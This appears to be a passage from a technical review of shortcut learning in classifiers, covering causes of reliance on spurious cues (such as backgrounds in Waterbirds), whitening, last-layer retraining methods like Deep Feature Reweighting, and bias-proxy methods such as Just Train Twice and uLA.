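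Small models can fail in this way too. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The core feature equalled the label, and the cue was ten times larger and matched the label 90% of the time. The model fitted every training example, but on new examples it was about 90% accurate when cue and label agreed and about 30% accurate when they did not. The formula for orthogonal noise would put the average new minority example on the correct side of the decision boundary. But 1,000 noise vectors in 298 dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, and their overlap seems to make the failure worse.

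Larger models may also help. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained models using ERM without group weights and found that increasing model size did not hurt worst-group performance in any comparison. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18, but on CelebA size made little difference.

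The two studies are compatible because they start from different baselines. Sagawa and colleagues also found that ERM does badly on minority groups at every model size. Small models do well only when training weights the groups equally, and larger models lose this advantage. The improvement on Waterbirds appeared only with pretraining, which may have made the birds' own features easier to use. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* gives a theoretical case in which size always helps, but Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) assume that the correct rule differs between the majority and the minority. That assumption doesn't hold in Waterbirds, where a gull is a waterbird on any background.

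### Geometric and statistical causes

If the label, core feature and cue each take two values and there is no noise, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue no matter how strongly the cue correlates with the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from this result in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and identify two separate reasons why real classifiers still use the cue.

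They call the first a geometric skew. In the image collections they studied, a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more images, probably because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that separates all the images without the cue, and w_min the shortest that separates only the minority images. As the minority is small, w_min is much shorter. The max-margin classifier can save on weight by using the cue for the majority and something close to w_min for the rest. For a cue of size 1, they prove that its weight w_sp satisfies

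$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

If r is 0.04, for example, the cue's weight must be at least 0.6, and if r is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero. The worked case has the same skew. Without the cue, separating the 50 minority images requires a squared norm of 0.11, and separating all 1,000 images requires 0.71. The skew does not depend on the classifier memorizing individual images, so it can also arise when some birds are harder to recognize than others.

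The second cause, a statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start of training, every image has about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average correlation between each feature and the label. With 95% of images in the majority and a cue of size 5, the first step moves the cue's weight 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 times as far as the core weight. The cue's contribution to the score (its weight times its size) grows 22.5 times as fast as the core feature's. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same quantity in its condition for simplicity bias in a linear model, which is that the cue's size times (2p − 1), where p is the majority share, must exceed the core feature's size.

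Later steps can undo this early lead, but very slowly. The gradients shrink as the images' losses shrink, so the cue's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. The share at step 1,000 would not halve until about step one million. A developer who trains until accuracy stops improving will therefore stop long before the cue's influence has gone.

Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two causes by making a balanced dataset and copying its majority images until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. Copies leave the max-margin classifier unchanged because they add no constraints, so any increase in reliance on the cue must come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the dataset with copies relied on the cue more, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs.

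*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that a simpler or more strongly correlated cue slows a network's learning of the core feature, and that the network keeps its representation of the cue even after it has fully learned the core feature.

### Whitening as a test

If the classifier relies more on high-variance directions because they add less to the objective, then weighting all directions equally should reduce that reliance. Whitening does this by rescaling the data so that every principal direction has variance 1. The objective becomes the sum of v_k², with no denominators.

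Holstege and colleagues also show that the whitened problem is equivalent to minimizing the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. This penalizes margins that are larger than necessary. A large cue tends to produce such margins on majority images, so the penalty discourages relying on it. Puli and colleagues had already argued for equal margins and designed loss functions that rise again once a margin passes a threshold. On several image and text tasks, these losses performed as well as or better than methods that train two networks in turn.

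Whitening removes the advantage of a large cue. In simulations with the same cue size, noise length and 10% minority as the worked case, it gave nearly perfect accuracy in every group when there were fewer noise features than images, and it still did much better than ordinary training when there were more. It would not change the worked case itself, because every image there has its own noise direction, which lets a classifier memorize the images even after whitening. Ordinary training already gives every image in that case a margin of exactly 1. Whitening with the exact training covariance does the same, and only one combination of the training images can achieve this, so both methods produce the same classifier.

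For the test on real data, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on each benchmark, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to its features. On Waterbirds, whitening the features first raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no rescaling and by 23.6 points over standardization, the usual rescaling of each feature separately. Standardization was about 10 points worse than no rescaling. It leaves the correlations between features in place, so the principal directions still differ in variance.

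Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but it made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text benchmark. In MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "not", which is more common in contradictions.

Holstege and colleagues also checked whether whitening worked for the reason they proposed, by measuring how closely each probe's weights followed the high-variance directions. The ordinary probe followed them closely, and the whitened probe much less so. The same was true on MultiNLI, although accuracy barely changed there, probably because the high-variance directions in the text features do not correspond to the negation cue. Negation words may also be partly relevant to the task, since they can change what a sentence implies.

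The Waterbirds result is good evidence that variance is one reason probes use the background, since whitening used no information about backgrounds. It does not show how much of the failure is due to variance, because the whitened probe still made errors that could come from memorization, a statistical skew or the backbone. The backbones had also been fine-tuned on the skewed images, which probably increased the variance linked to the background, so the gain might be smaller for pretrained features without fine-tuning.

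Whitening can also amplify noise, because it divides by the standard deviation in each direction. Directions with almost no variance can grow enormously, even if they contain only noise. The problem is worst when the numbers of features and images are nearly equal. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjusted the estimated variances before dividing. Combined with last-layer retraining on balanced data, whitening improved the Waterbirds results further but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks.

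### When the core feature is the simpler one

Swapping the sizes of the two features in the worked case reverses the outcome. If the core feature is five times larger than the cue, with the same 50 minority images, the core feature contributes 0.96 to the score and the cue 0.02. The cue correlates with the label as strongly as before but now does almost no harm.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit appeared in its own colour in 99% of the training images, then tested on images where colour and digit were unrelated. They did the same with photographs, pairing each type of object with a type of image damage, such as blur.

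| Label to predict | Misleading cue | Accuracy after training on skewed data | Accuracy after training on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Image damage | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Image damage | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

A strong correlation between two features was harmful when one was the label but nearly harmless when they swapped roles. Nam and colleagues conclude that a cue is harmful only when it is easier to learn than the label, and *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. This reasoning would be circular if a feature were called "easy" just because the network used it. The balanced-data results partly guard against this, because networks predicted colour and image corruption more accurately than digits and objects even without a misleading cue.

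When the core feature is the easier one, removing simplicity bias can make a classifier worse. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared two optimizers, the procedures that update a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns strong features first, while Muon equalizes its updates across directions and learns strong and weak features at about the same time. The training images were handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the label. On digits without the pixel, SGD was more accurate when the training pixel was faint, and Muon was more accurate when it was bright. A developer who whitens features faces a similar choice, and cannot tell from the variances alone whether the strongest direction represents the bird or the lake.

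The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule p costs

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of images, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per image caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per image, while a digit rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The colour rule is cheaper up to 3,000 images, and the digit rule is cheaper after that. The worked case behaves similarly. With four times as many images and the same 5% minority, the core weight rises from 0.34 to 0.66 and the cue's contribution falls from 0.59 to 0.31.

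Marty and colleagues estimated these costs for coloured digits and predicted how many images a network would need before it switched from one feature to another. Across their settings, the predictions correlated with the observed switches at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only rules that use one feature each, but real networks switched gradually.

More data did not always help. In another version of the task, the images also carried watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but using them meant learning many arbitrary patterns. Networks relied on the digit when data were limited and switched to the watermarks once they had enough images. Simplicity bias keeps a classifier from relying on a complicated cue like this at first, but collecting more images from the same sources eventually lets the classifier learn it.

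## What last-layer retraining shows about frozen features

When a classifier labels a gull in a forest "landbird", its backbone may not encode the bird, or it may encode the bird while the last layer gives more weight to the trees. Fixing the first fault requires retraining the backbone, but the second needs only a new last layer, which a developer can fit in minutes.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished the two by removing the background. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

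| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| None (all on grey) | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network that had never trained on pictures of waterbirds on land recognized birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds. The networks' score for a whole picture was close to the sum of their scores for the bird on grey and for the background with no bird. A network therefore misclassifies a picture when the background score favors the wrong class by more than the bird score favors the right one.

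Reversing the task gave similar results. When the label was the background and the bird was the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at a correlation of 95%, but accuracy was 93.1% on backgrounds with no bird. In a pretrained network, neither the bird nor the background seems to be a much easier cue than the other. With coloured digits, by contrast, the digits hardly interfered with predicting colour.

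### Deep Feature Reweighting, step by step

If the features already describe the bird, new weights should repair the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues called their method for finding those weights Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the biased training set.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the backbone and compute the feature vector h of every held-out image. For ResNet-50, h has 2,048 numbers.
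3. Keep all the held-out images from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group. The full validation sets allow 4 × 133 = 532 images on Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 on CelebA.
4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a new last layer to the m images drawn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different draws, and average the weights.

With labels y_i of +1 or −1, step 4 is a logistic regression:

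$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i (w\cdot h_i + b)}\big) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|.$$

The last term penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This helps because there are more features than images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, lower than the main results below.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
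|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The gains over ERM are far larger than the sampling error, but the differences from Group DRO are not. Because of labelling errors, a classifier that recognized every bird would score only about 93% on Waterbirds, and the score here is close to that. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, while DFR needs them only for the held-out images. But DFR also trains on those images, whereas Group DRO uses them only to choose settings.

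Even a very poor classifier could have good features. One Waterbirds network, trained by ERM with a heavier weight penalty, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, which DFR raised to 88.0%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that Group DRO's advantage comes largely from better last-layer weights, and that it does little to improve how the backbone represents the core feature. On a synthetic task where individual neurons could be matched to features, *Complexity Matters* found that retraining sharply lowered the weights on neurons for the spurious cue relative to those for the core feature.

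The new last layer should be trained on images that were not used to train the backbone. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the backbone's training images instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. This is probably because the backbone had memorized the few minority images, so their features no longer resembled those of new minority images. To test this, they left the minority images out when training the backbone and used them only for the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 89.0%, even though the backbone was trained on fewer images. On Waterbirds it barely changed, at 89.9%.

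### Retraining without balanced groups

DFR needs group labels for its held-out images. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested whether it could work without these labels. They retrained the last layer on half of each validation set, either leaving the data unbalanced, balancing the classes, or balancing the groups as DFR does.

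| Classifier | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| New last layer, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| New last layer, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% |

On Waterbirds, retraining helped even with no balancing, and balancing the classes worked as well as balancing the groups. This is mostly because the validation set's backgrounds are already balanced for each kind of bird, so balancing the classes makes each group exactly 25% of the data. In CelebA's validation set, balancing the classes raises the share of blond men only from 0.9% to 3.0%, and class-balanced retraining falls 13 points short of DFR.

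Last-layer retraining gave a large gain even when the groups were not perfectly balanced. In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues began with equal groups and replaced part of the worst group with other images of the same class. On CelebA, for example, they replaced three-quarters of the 92 blond men with blond women, leaving 23 men among 368 images. Averaged over four benchmarks, two of them text, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the improvement over ERM that equal groups gave.

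LaBonte and colleagues split a dataset at random, trained the network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Compared with class-balanced ERM on the whole dataset, this improved worst-group accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, by up to 17 points, without any group labels. Both parts had the same shortage of minority images, so there was no obvious reason why retraining on the smaller part would help. They called this a "free lunch" and left the explanation to later work.

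### Neural collapse does not explain the gain

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first considered, but eventually rejected, an explanation based on neural collapse, the tendency for the features of all training images in a class to shrink towards the class average late in training. Because most training waterbirds are on water, those images would mostly determine the class average, and the last layer would fit that average. The features of held-out images would keep their natural spread, so retraining on them would move the last layer towards the max-margin classifier, which has the best possible worst-group accuracy in some theoretical settings.

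To look for collapse, they measured how much features vary within classes compared with how far apart the classes are:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big),$$

where K is the number of classes, the two Σ are covariance matrices and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for an inverse when a matrix has none. Complete collapse would bring the value to zero. For ResNet-50 they used the 100,352 numbers that the network produces before it pools them into 2,048. Storing both matrices would take about 150 GiB of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated the value from random vectors, which took 2.3 MiB.

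The value fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was similar on training and held-out images.

The second half of the explanation failed too. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained last layer was still some distance from the max-margin classifier. The theory in the previous section describes the classifier that training would eventually reach, but ordinary retraining stops well before then. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA. Those correlations come from only three training runs, so the absence of collapse and the slow convergence are better evidence against the explanation.

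### Changing the ratio of minority to majority images

Hill and colleagues then tested whether retraining helps simply because the held-out images are better balanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images within each class, using 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The lowest ratio is about that of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set. They set the ratio separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the classes equal in size and the total number of images in each set constant. They trained the comparison network with ERM on both sets together, so retraining did not benefit from extra data.

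Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it made the classifier worse when the held-out set's ratio was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio. The same pattern appeared with a small transformer in place of ResNet-50.

They also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retraining. The average correlation is 0.93 on Waterbirds and 0.74 on CelebA, where individual correlations range from 0.35 to 0.93. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each correlation seems to be computed from only five points. With five points, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99.

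Each coefficient also appears to be computed with the held-out ratio fixed while the training ratio changes. If so, a high value means that both classifiers improve as the training set becomes more balanced, which would also happen if balanced training produced better features. The direct comparison of ratios is stronger evidence for the effect of held-out balance.

A check on the ordinary benchmarks gave a consistent result. This time the held-out Waterbirds images came from the imbalanced training set instead of the balanced validation set. Without class balancing, retraining did worse than ERM or came within one standard deviation of it on all four benchmarks.

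That leaves the gains that LaBonte and colleagues had found. Hill and colleagues attribute them to two things:

- On CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the ERM baseline was weak. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by drawing the rarer class more often. This can badly damage worst-group accuracy when the whole network is training, but it does little harm when only the last layer is.
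- On Waterbirds, the last layer had trained on the more balanced validation set.

The second reason does not explain every gain, because LaBonte and colleagues also report one on Waterbirds when both parts came from the training set. In a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments, retraining also beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that which images were held out may matter in these cases. Better group balance therefore accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of the benefit of retraining.

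How to balance the groups is less settled. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% on CelebA by discarding images until the groups were equal in size, but only 67.7% by keeping every held-out image and drawing from each group equally often. Hill and colleagues also found that discarding images worked better on CelebA. But LaBonte and colleagues reached 87.0% by drawing from each group equally often, so other training settings probably caused part of the 20-point difference.

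### How Automatic Feature Reweighting balances groups

A developer without group labels can still shift the balance by giving more weight to images that the first classifier gets wrong. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training images, then retrain its last layer on the other 20%. Image i in that second part has the weight

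$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma\, \hat p_i},$$

where n_y is the number of images with label y, and p̂_i is the probability that the first classifier gave to the correct label. The first factor balances the classes. The second raises the weight of images with a low p̂_i, and γ sets how strongly. A further penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

Suppose the first classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for a waterbird on land. With γ = 4.4, the image on land gets e^(4.4 × 0.85), or about 42, times the weight of the image on water. Waterbirds on water outnumber those on land by 19 to 1 in the training set, so this weighting can more than make up for the shortage.

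Real images vary more than this, but the totals follow the same pattern. With γ = 0, which Hill and colleagues point out is class-balanced retraining, each of the two minority groups in Waterbirds has about 2.5% of the total weight. At γ = 4.4, Qiu and colleagues measured 15% and 31% for the minority groups, and 23% and 31% for the majority groups. The formula works without information about backgrounds because ERM makes most of its mistakes on birds with the unusual background.

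Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds but only 82.0% on CelebA, where no value of γ came close to balancing the groups. The first classifier often misclassifies both blond women and blond men, and there are about 16 times as many blond women. Raising γ therefore adds far more total weight to the blond women than to the blond men. With weights that did balance the groups, the same features reached a worst-group accuracy of 86%.

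A better formula for the weights would not solve this, because the first classifier's predictions and the true labels do not contain enough information to separate blond men from blond women who are hard to classify. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to compute the most balanced weights possible from those inputs, and it could not balance CelebA either.

The method still needs some group labels to choose γ and the penalty strength, though very few may be enough. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly its full gain with five labelled validation images, whereas DFR overfitted the same five and did worse than ERM. On CelebA, DFR did better than this method when group labels were plentiful.

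### Fine-tuned backbones and backbones that never saw the biased data

Most of these experiments start from ImageNet weights, fine-tune the whole network on the biased images, and then freeze it. The frozen features therefore come from two rounds of training, and the network could have learned the core feature in either. Kirichenko and colleagues tested each round's contribution by leaving out one at a time, always fitting the last layer to balanced validation images.

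| Training of the backbone | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Biased data only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from ImageNet, and a last layer retrained on a backbone that was trained only on the 4,795 biased images does little better than guessing. The good results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that ERM learns core features from biased data. CelebA provides much better evidence. Its training set is over 30 times as large, and retraining the last layer of a network that started from random weights raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. The network had learned to recognize blond hair from the biased photographs, but its original last layer gave hair too little weight.

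Fine-tuning on biased data improved the features on both benchmarks, but it may not always do so. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses when ERM helps or harms later retraining. This depends on how much of the label each feature leaves unexplained, even with the best possible classifier. ERM learns the core feature well only if the unexplained part is much smaller for the core feature than for the cue. If it is larger for the core feature, ERM can leave the backbone with worse features for retraining than it had at the start. This might happen when experts often disagree about a diagnosis but the hospital is easy to identify from the image.

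### When a new last layer is not enough

A last layer can ignore the background only if the features represent bird and background in different directions. Suppose the label y and the background z are each +1 or −1, and an image's feature vector is

$$h = y\,u + z\,v + \text{noise},$$

where u and v are directions of length 1 with an angle θ between them, and the noise is equally large in every direction. A last layer w that ignores the background must be perpendicular to v. Among such layers of length 1, the best one responds to the bird with strength

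$$w \cdot u = \sin\theta.$$

A last layer that ignores the background keeps the whole bird signal when the bird and background directions in the frozen features are 90 degrees apart, half of it at 30 degrees and about 17% at 10 degrees. Larger weights can restore the signal, but they amplify the noise by the same factor. At 0 degrees, no last layer can use the bird without also using the background.

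Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, studied this problem, called entanglement, in three backbones that had never been trained on Waterbirds. They first tried to delete the features that describe the background. They scored each feature by how strongly the bird's pixels affected it compared with the surrounding pixels, and kept the highest-scoring features.

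With ImageNet features from ResNet-50, an ordinary linear probe had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, and keeping only the best 100 features raised it to 67.7%. With DINOv2, deleting features only made the probe worse. Its individual features seem to mix bird and background, so none is safe to discard.

A linear layer can combine many features, so bird and background may have different directions even when single features mix the two. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore learned a linear transformation that splits the feature vector into three parts, one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and one that holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original. They used group labels to balance the training data and penalized statistical dependence between the first two parts. A probe on the bird part of the ResNet-50 features reached 78.7%, and reducing that part to its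 20 main directions raised this to 81.7%.

This was close to the 82.9% that Darbinyan and colleagues treat as an upper bound. They obtained that figure from probes trained on about as many images as the training set contains, but with balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues exceeded this bound, reaching 88.7% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and far fewer images. Unlike Darbinyan and colleagues, they balanced the classes as well as the backgrounds and penalized large weights. Bird and background are thus entangled in these features, but a linear layer can largely separate them when its training images show both backgrounds. Whitening also changes the directions a probe relies on, and it needs no group labels.

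Retraining the last layer helps less with some cues. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, so Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a last layer on pictures whose normal textures had been replaced. They tested it on images where shape and texture conflict. Among decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised it to 81%. The frozen backbone evidently encoded some shape information, but much less than it could have learned. A background-invariant backbone would prevent the last layer from relying on the background, because its features would contain no information about it.

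Chest X-rays may be a similar case. Qiu and colleagues report that, for pneumonia in images from two sources, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 4.4% and DFR reached 59.8%, which is still not far above guessing. The frozen features may contain little information about pneumonia once the source no longer helps predict it, or pneumonia may be hard to recognize in these images. Training a network on data without the spurious correlation would help distinguish these explanations.

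The backbone can also fail to learn the core feature when the cue predicts the label perfectly in training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, using a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue and a second picture as the core feature. They trained networks from random weights and then fitted a new last layer to balanced images. As a control, they fitted a new last layer in the same way on a backbone trained only on the 0s and 1s. Any accuracy in the control must come from general-purpose features, since that backbone was never trained on the second pictures.

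When the second picture was a handwritten 7 or 9, retraining gave 99% accuracy against 92% for the control, so the network had learned something about the core feature even though it could have classified the training images without it. When the second picture was a car or a truck, retraining did no better than the control's 61%. With a correlation of 99% or 95%, retraining beat the control on every version of the task. A few exceptions to the correlation in the training data were enough for the network to learn the harder feature, while still relying mainly on the easier one.

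Last-layer retraining also needs minority images. The Waterbirds backbone that trained without them reached 89.9% only because its new last layer was trained on some. If the held-out images include none either, DFR can't balance the groups, and Automatic Feature Reweighting has no minority images to upweight. Very small groups cause a milder problem, because DFR can draw only as many images from each group as the smallest one contains. This may partly explain why last-layer retraining came second to last on NICO++, where some groups have only a handful of images.

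## Bias proxies built on a frozen backbone

Deep Feature Reweighting needs a few hundred images on which someone has recorded the cue. Without these records, developers can use a bias proxy, a deliberately limited classifier trained on the ordinary labels. If the cue is easier to learn than the core feature, the proxy relies on the cue, and most of its mistakes fall on images where cue and label disagree. Automatic Feature Reweighting also uses a first classifier's mistakes, but the methods in this section use one designed so that its mistakes reveal the cue.

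In the earlier collection of 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, 95% of each are on their usual background. A proxy that used only the background would predict "waterbird" whenever there was water in the picture. Comparing its predictions with the labels would sort the pictures into the four groups without any background labels. For example, the 25 pictures with the label "waterbird" and the prediction "landbird" would be the waterbirds on land. Real proxies sort the pictures less accurately, because they misclassify some majority images that are hard and get some minority images right by using what they have learned about birds.

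### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Nam and colleagues based their method, Learning from Failure, on how losses change during training. When a misleading cue was easier to learn than the label, the loss on majority images fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on minority images rose at first and fell later. When the cue was harder to learn, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. An easy cue is therefore best detected from the mistakes a network makes early in training.

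The method trains a proxy and a main network side by side. To strengthen what the proxy learns early on, Nam and colleagues gave it a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where p is the probability that the proxy gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the ordinary gradient. With q = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient, and an image with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The proxy thus learns mainly from images it already gets right, which reinforces the first rule it found.

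The main network trains with the ordinary loss, but each image has the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where ℓ_B is the proxy's ordinary loss on the image and ℓ_D is the main network's. An image with losses of 3 and 1 has a weight of 0.75, and one with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 has a weight of 0.1. On coloured digits with 99.5% of the training images in their usual colour, this raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO reached 59.7% with the help of colour labels.

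*Just Train Twice* trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. It is simpler than Learning from Failure because it collects those images once, before the second network starts training. With settings chosen on group-labelled validation images, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 78.0% and 77.2% for Learning from Failure.

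On Waterbirds, the collected images include 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but those 49 make up only 19% of the set. The other shares below follow from how over-represented each group was.

| Group | Share of training set | Share of collected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | under 2% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | about 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | about 53% |

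More than half of the "errors" are majority images, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class and the first network tends to predict "landbird". These images still help, since removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every collected image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%. The method seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and the choice of images within each group makes little difference. Hill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about last-layer retraining.

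The first network's errors are useful only if training stops at the right time. Early in training, it makes errors of many kinds. Once it has learned the cue, its errors concentrate in the minority groups. If training continues, the network memorizes those images too, and no errors remain. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and less well with fewer or more.

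On CelebA, one pass is the usual choice. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), which looks for a less biased subnetwork inside a trained network, also uses a one-pass network's predictions as substitute cue labels there. One pass on CelebA is closer to fifty on Waterbirds than it looks, because CelebA is much larger. One pass through CelebA processes about 163,000 images, and fifty passes through Waterbirds process about 240,000. No rule gives the right stopping time in advance, and on UrbanCars a single extra pass changed which of the two cues the method corrected.

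### How uLA works

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, built the proxy on a frozen backbone. A linear probe has few parameters, so it is less able than a whole network to memorize the exceptions. Their method is called uLA, for unsupervised logit adjustment. A logit is the score that a network gives to a label before it converts the scores into probabilities. The steps are as follows:

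1. Pretrain a backbone on the training images by self-supervision, without using their labels.
2. Freeze the backbone and fit a linear probe to the ordinary labels. This probe is the bias proxy, and b(x) is its prediction for image x.
3. Compare the proxy's predictions with the labels across the training set to estimate p̂(y | b), the share of images with label y among those for which the proxy predicts b.
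4. Start a second network from the same pretrained backbone, with all its weights free to change, and train it on the adjusted probabilities

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid b(x))\big),$$

where h(x)_y is the network's own logit for label y and η sets the strength of the adjustment.

5. At test time, drop the proxy and the logarithm, and predict the label with the highest h(x)_y.

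Only the proxy uses frozen features, since the final classifier is a fine-tuned network. Step 3 divides the proxy's logits by a temperature τ and adds up the resulting probabilities instead of counting its top predictions. A low τ pushes those probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Bayes' theorem explains the adjustment. If z is the true value of the cue, then

$$p(y \mid x, z) \;\propto\; p(x \mid y, z)\; p(y \mid z).$$

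The last factor is the probability of each label given the background alone. Because the training formula already contains an estimate of it, the network only has to learn the rest. In a test set where every pairing of bird and background is equally common, this factor is the same for every label, so dropping it is correct. Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that, with true cue values and a sufficiently flexible network, the procedure maximizes a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, but their proof does not cover the errors of a real proxy.

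Suppose the proxy classifies a waterbird as a landbird. In the collection of 1,000 birds, 25 of the 500 pictures with that prediction show waterbirds, so the estimated probabilities are 0.05 for "waterbird" and 0.95 for "landbird". Their logarithms are −3.00 and −0.05. If the network's own logits are equal and η is 1, the adjusted probability of "waterbird" is 0.05. The network needs a logit difference of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in favour of "waterbird" to reach even odds and about 5.9 to reach 95%, and that difference can only come from evidence of a waterbird in the picture.

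A waterbird on water starts from an adjusted probability of 0.95, so the network has little left to learn from it. The same holds for a landbird on land.

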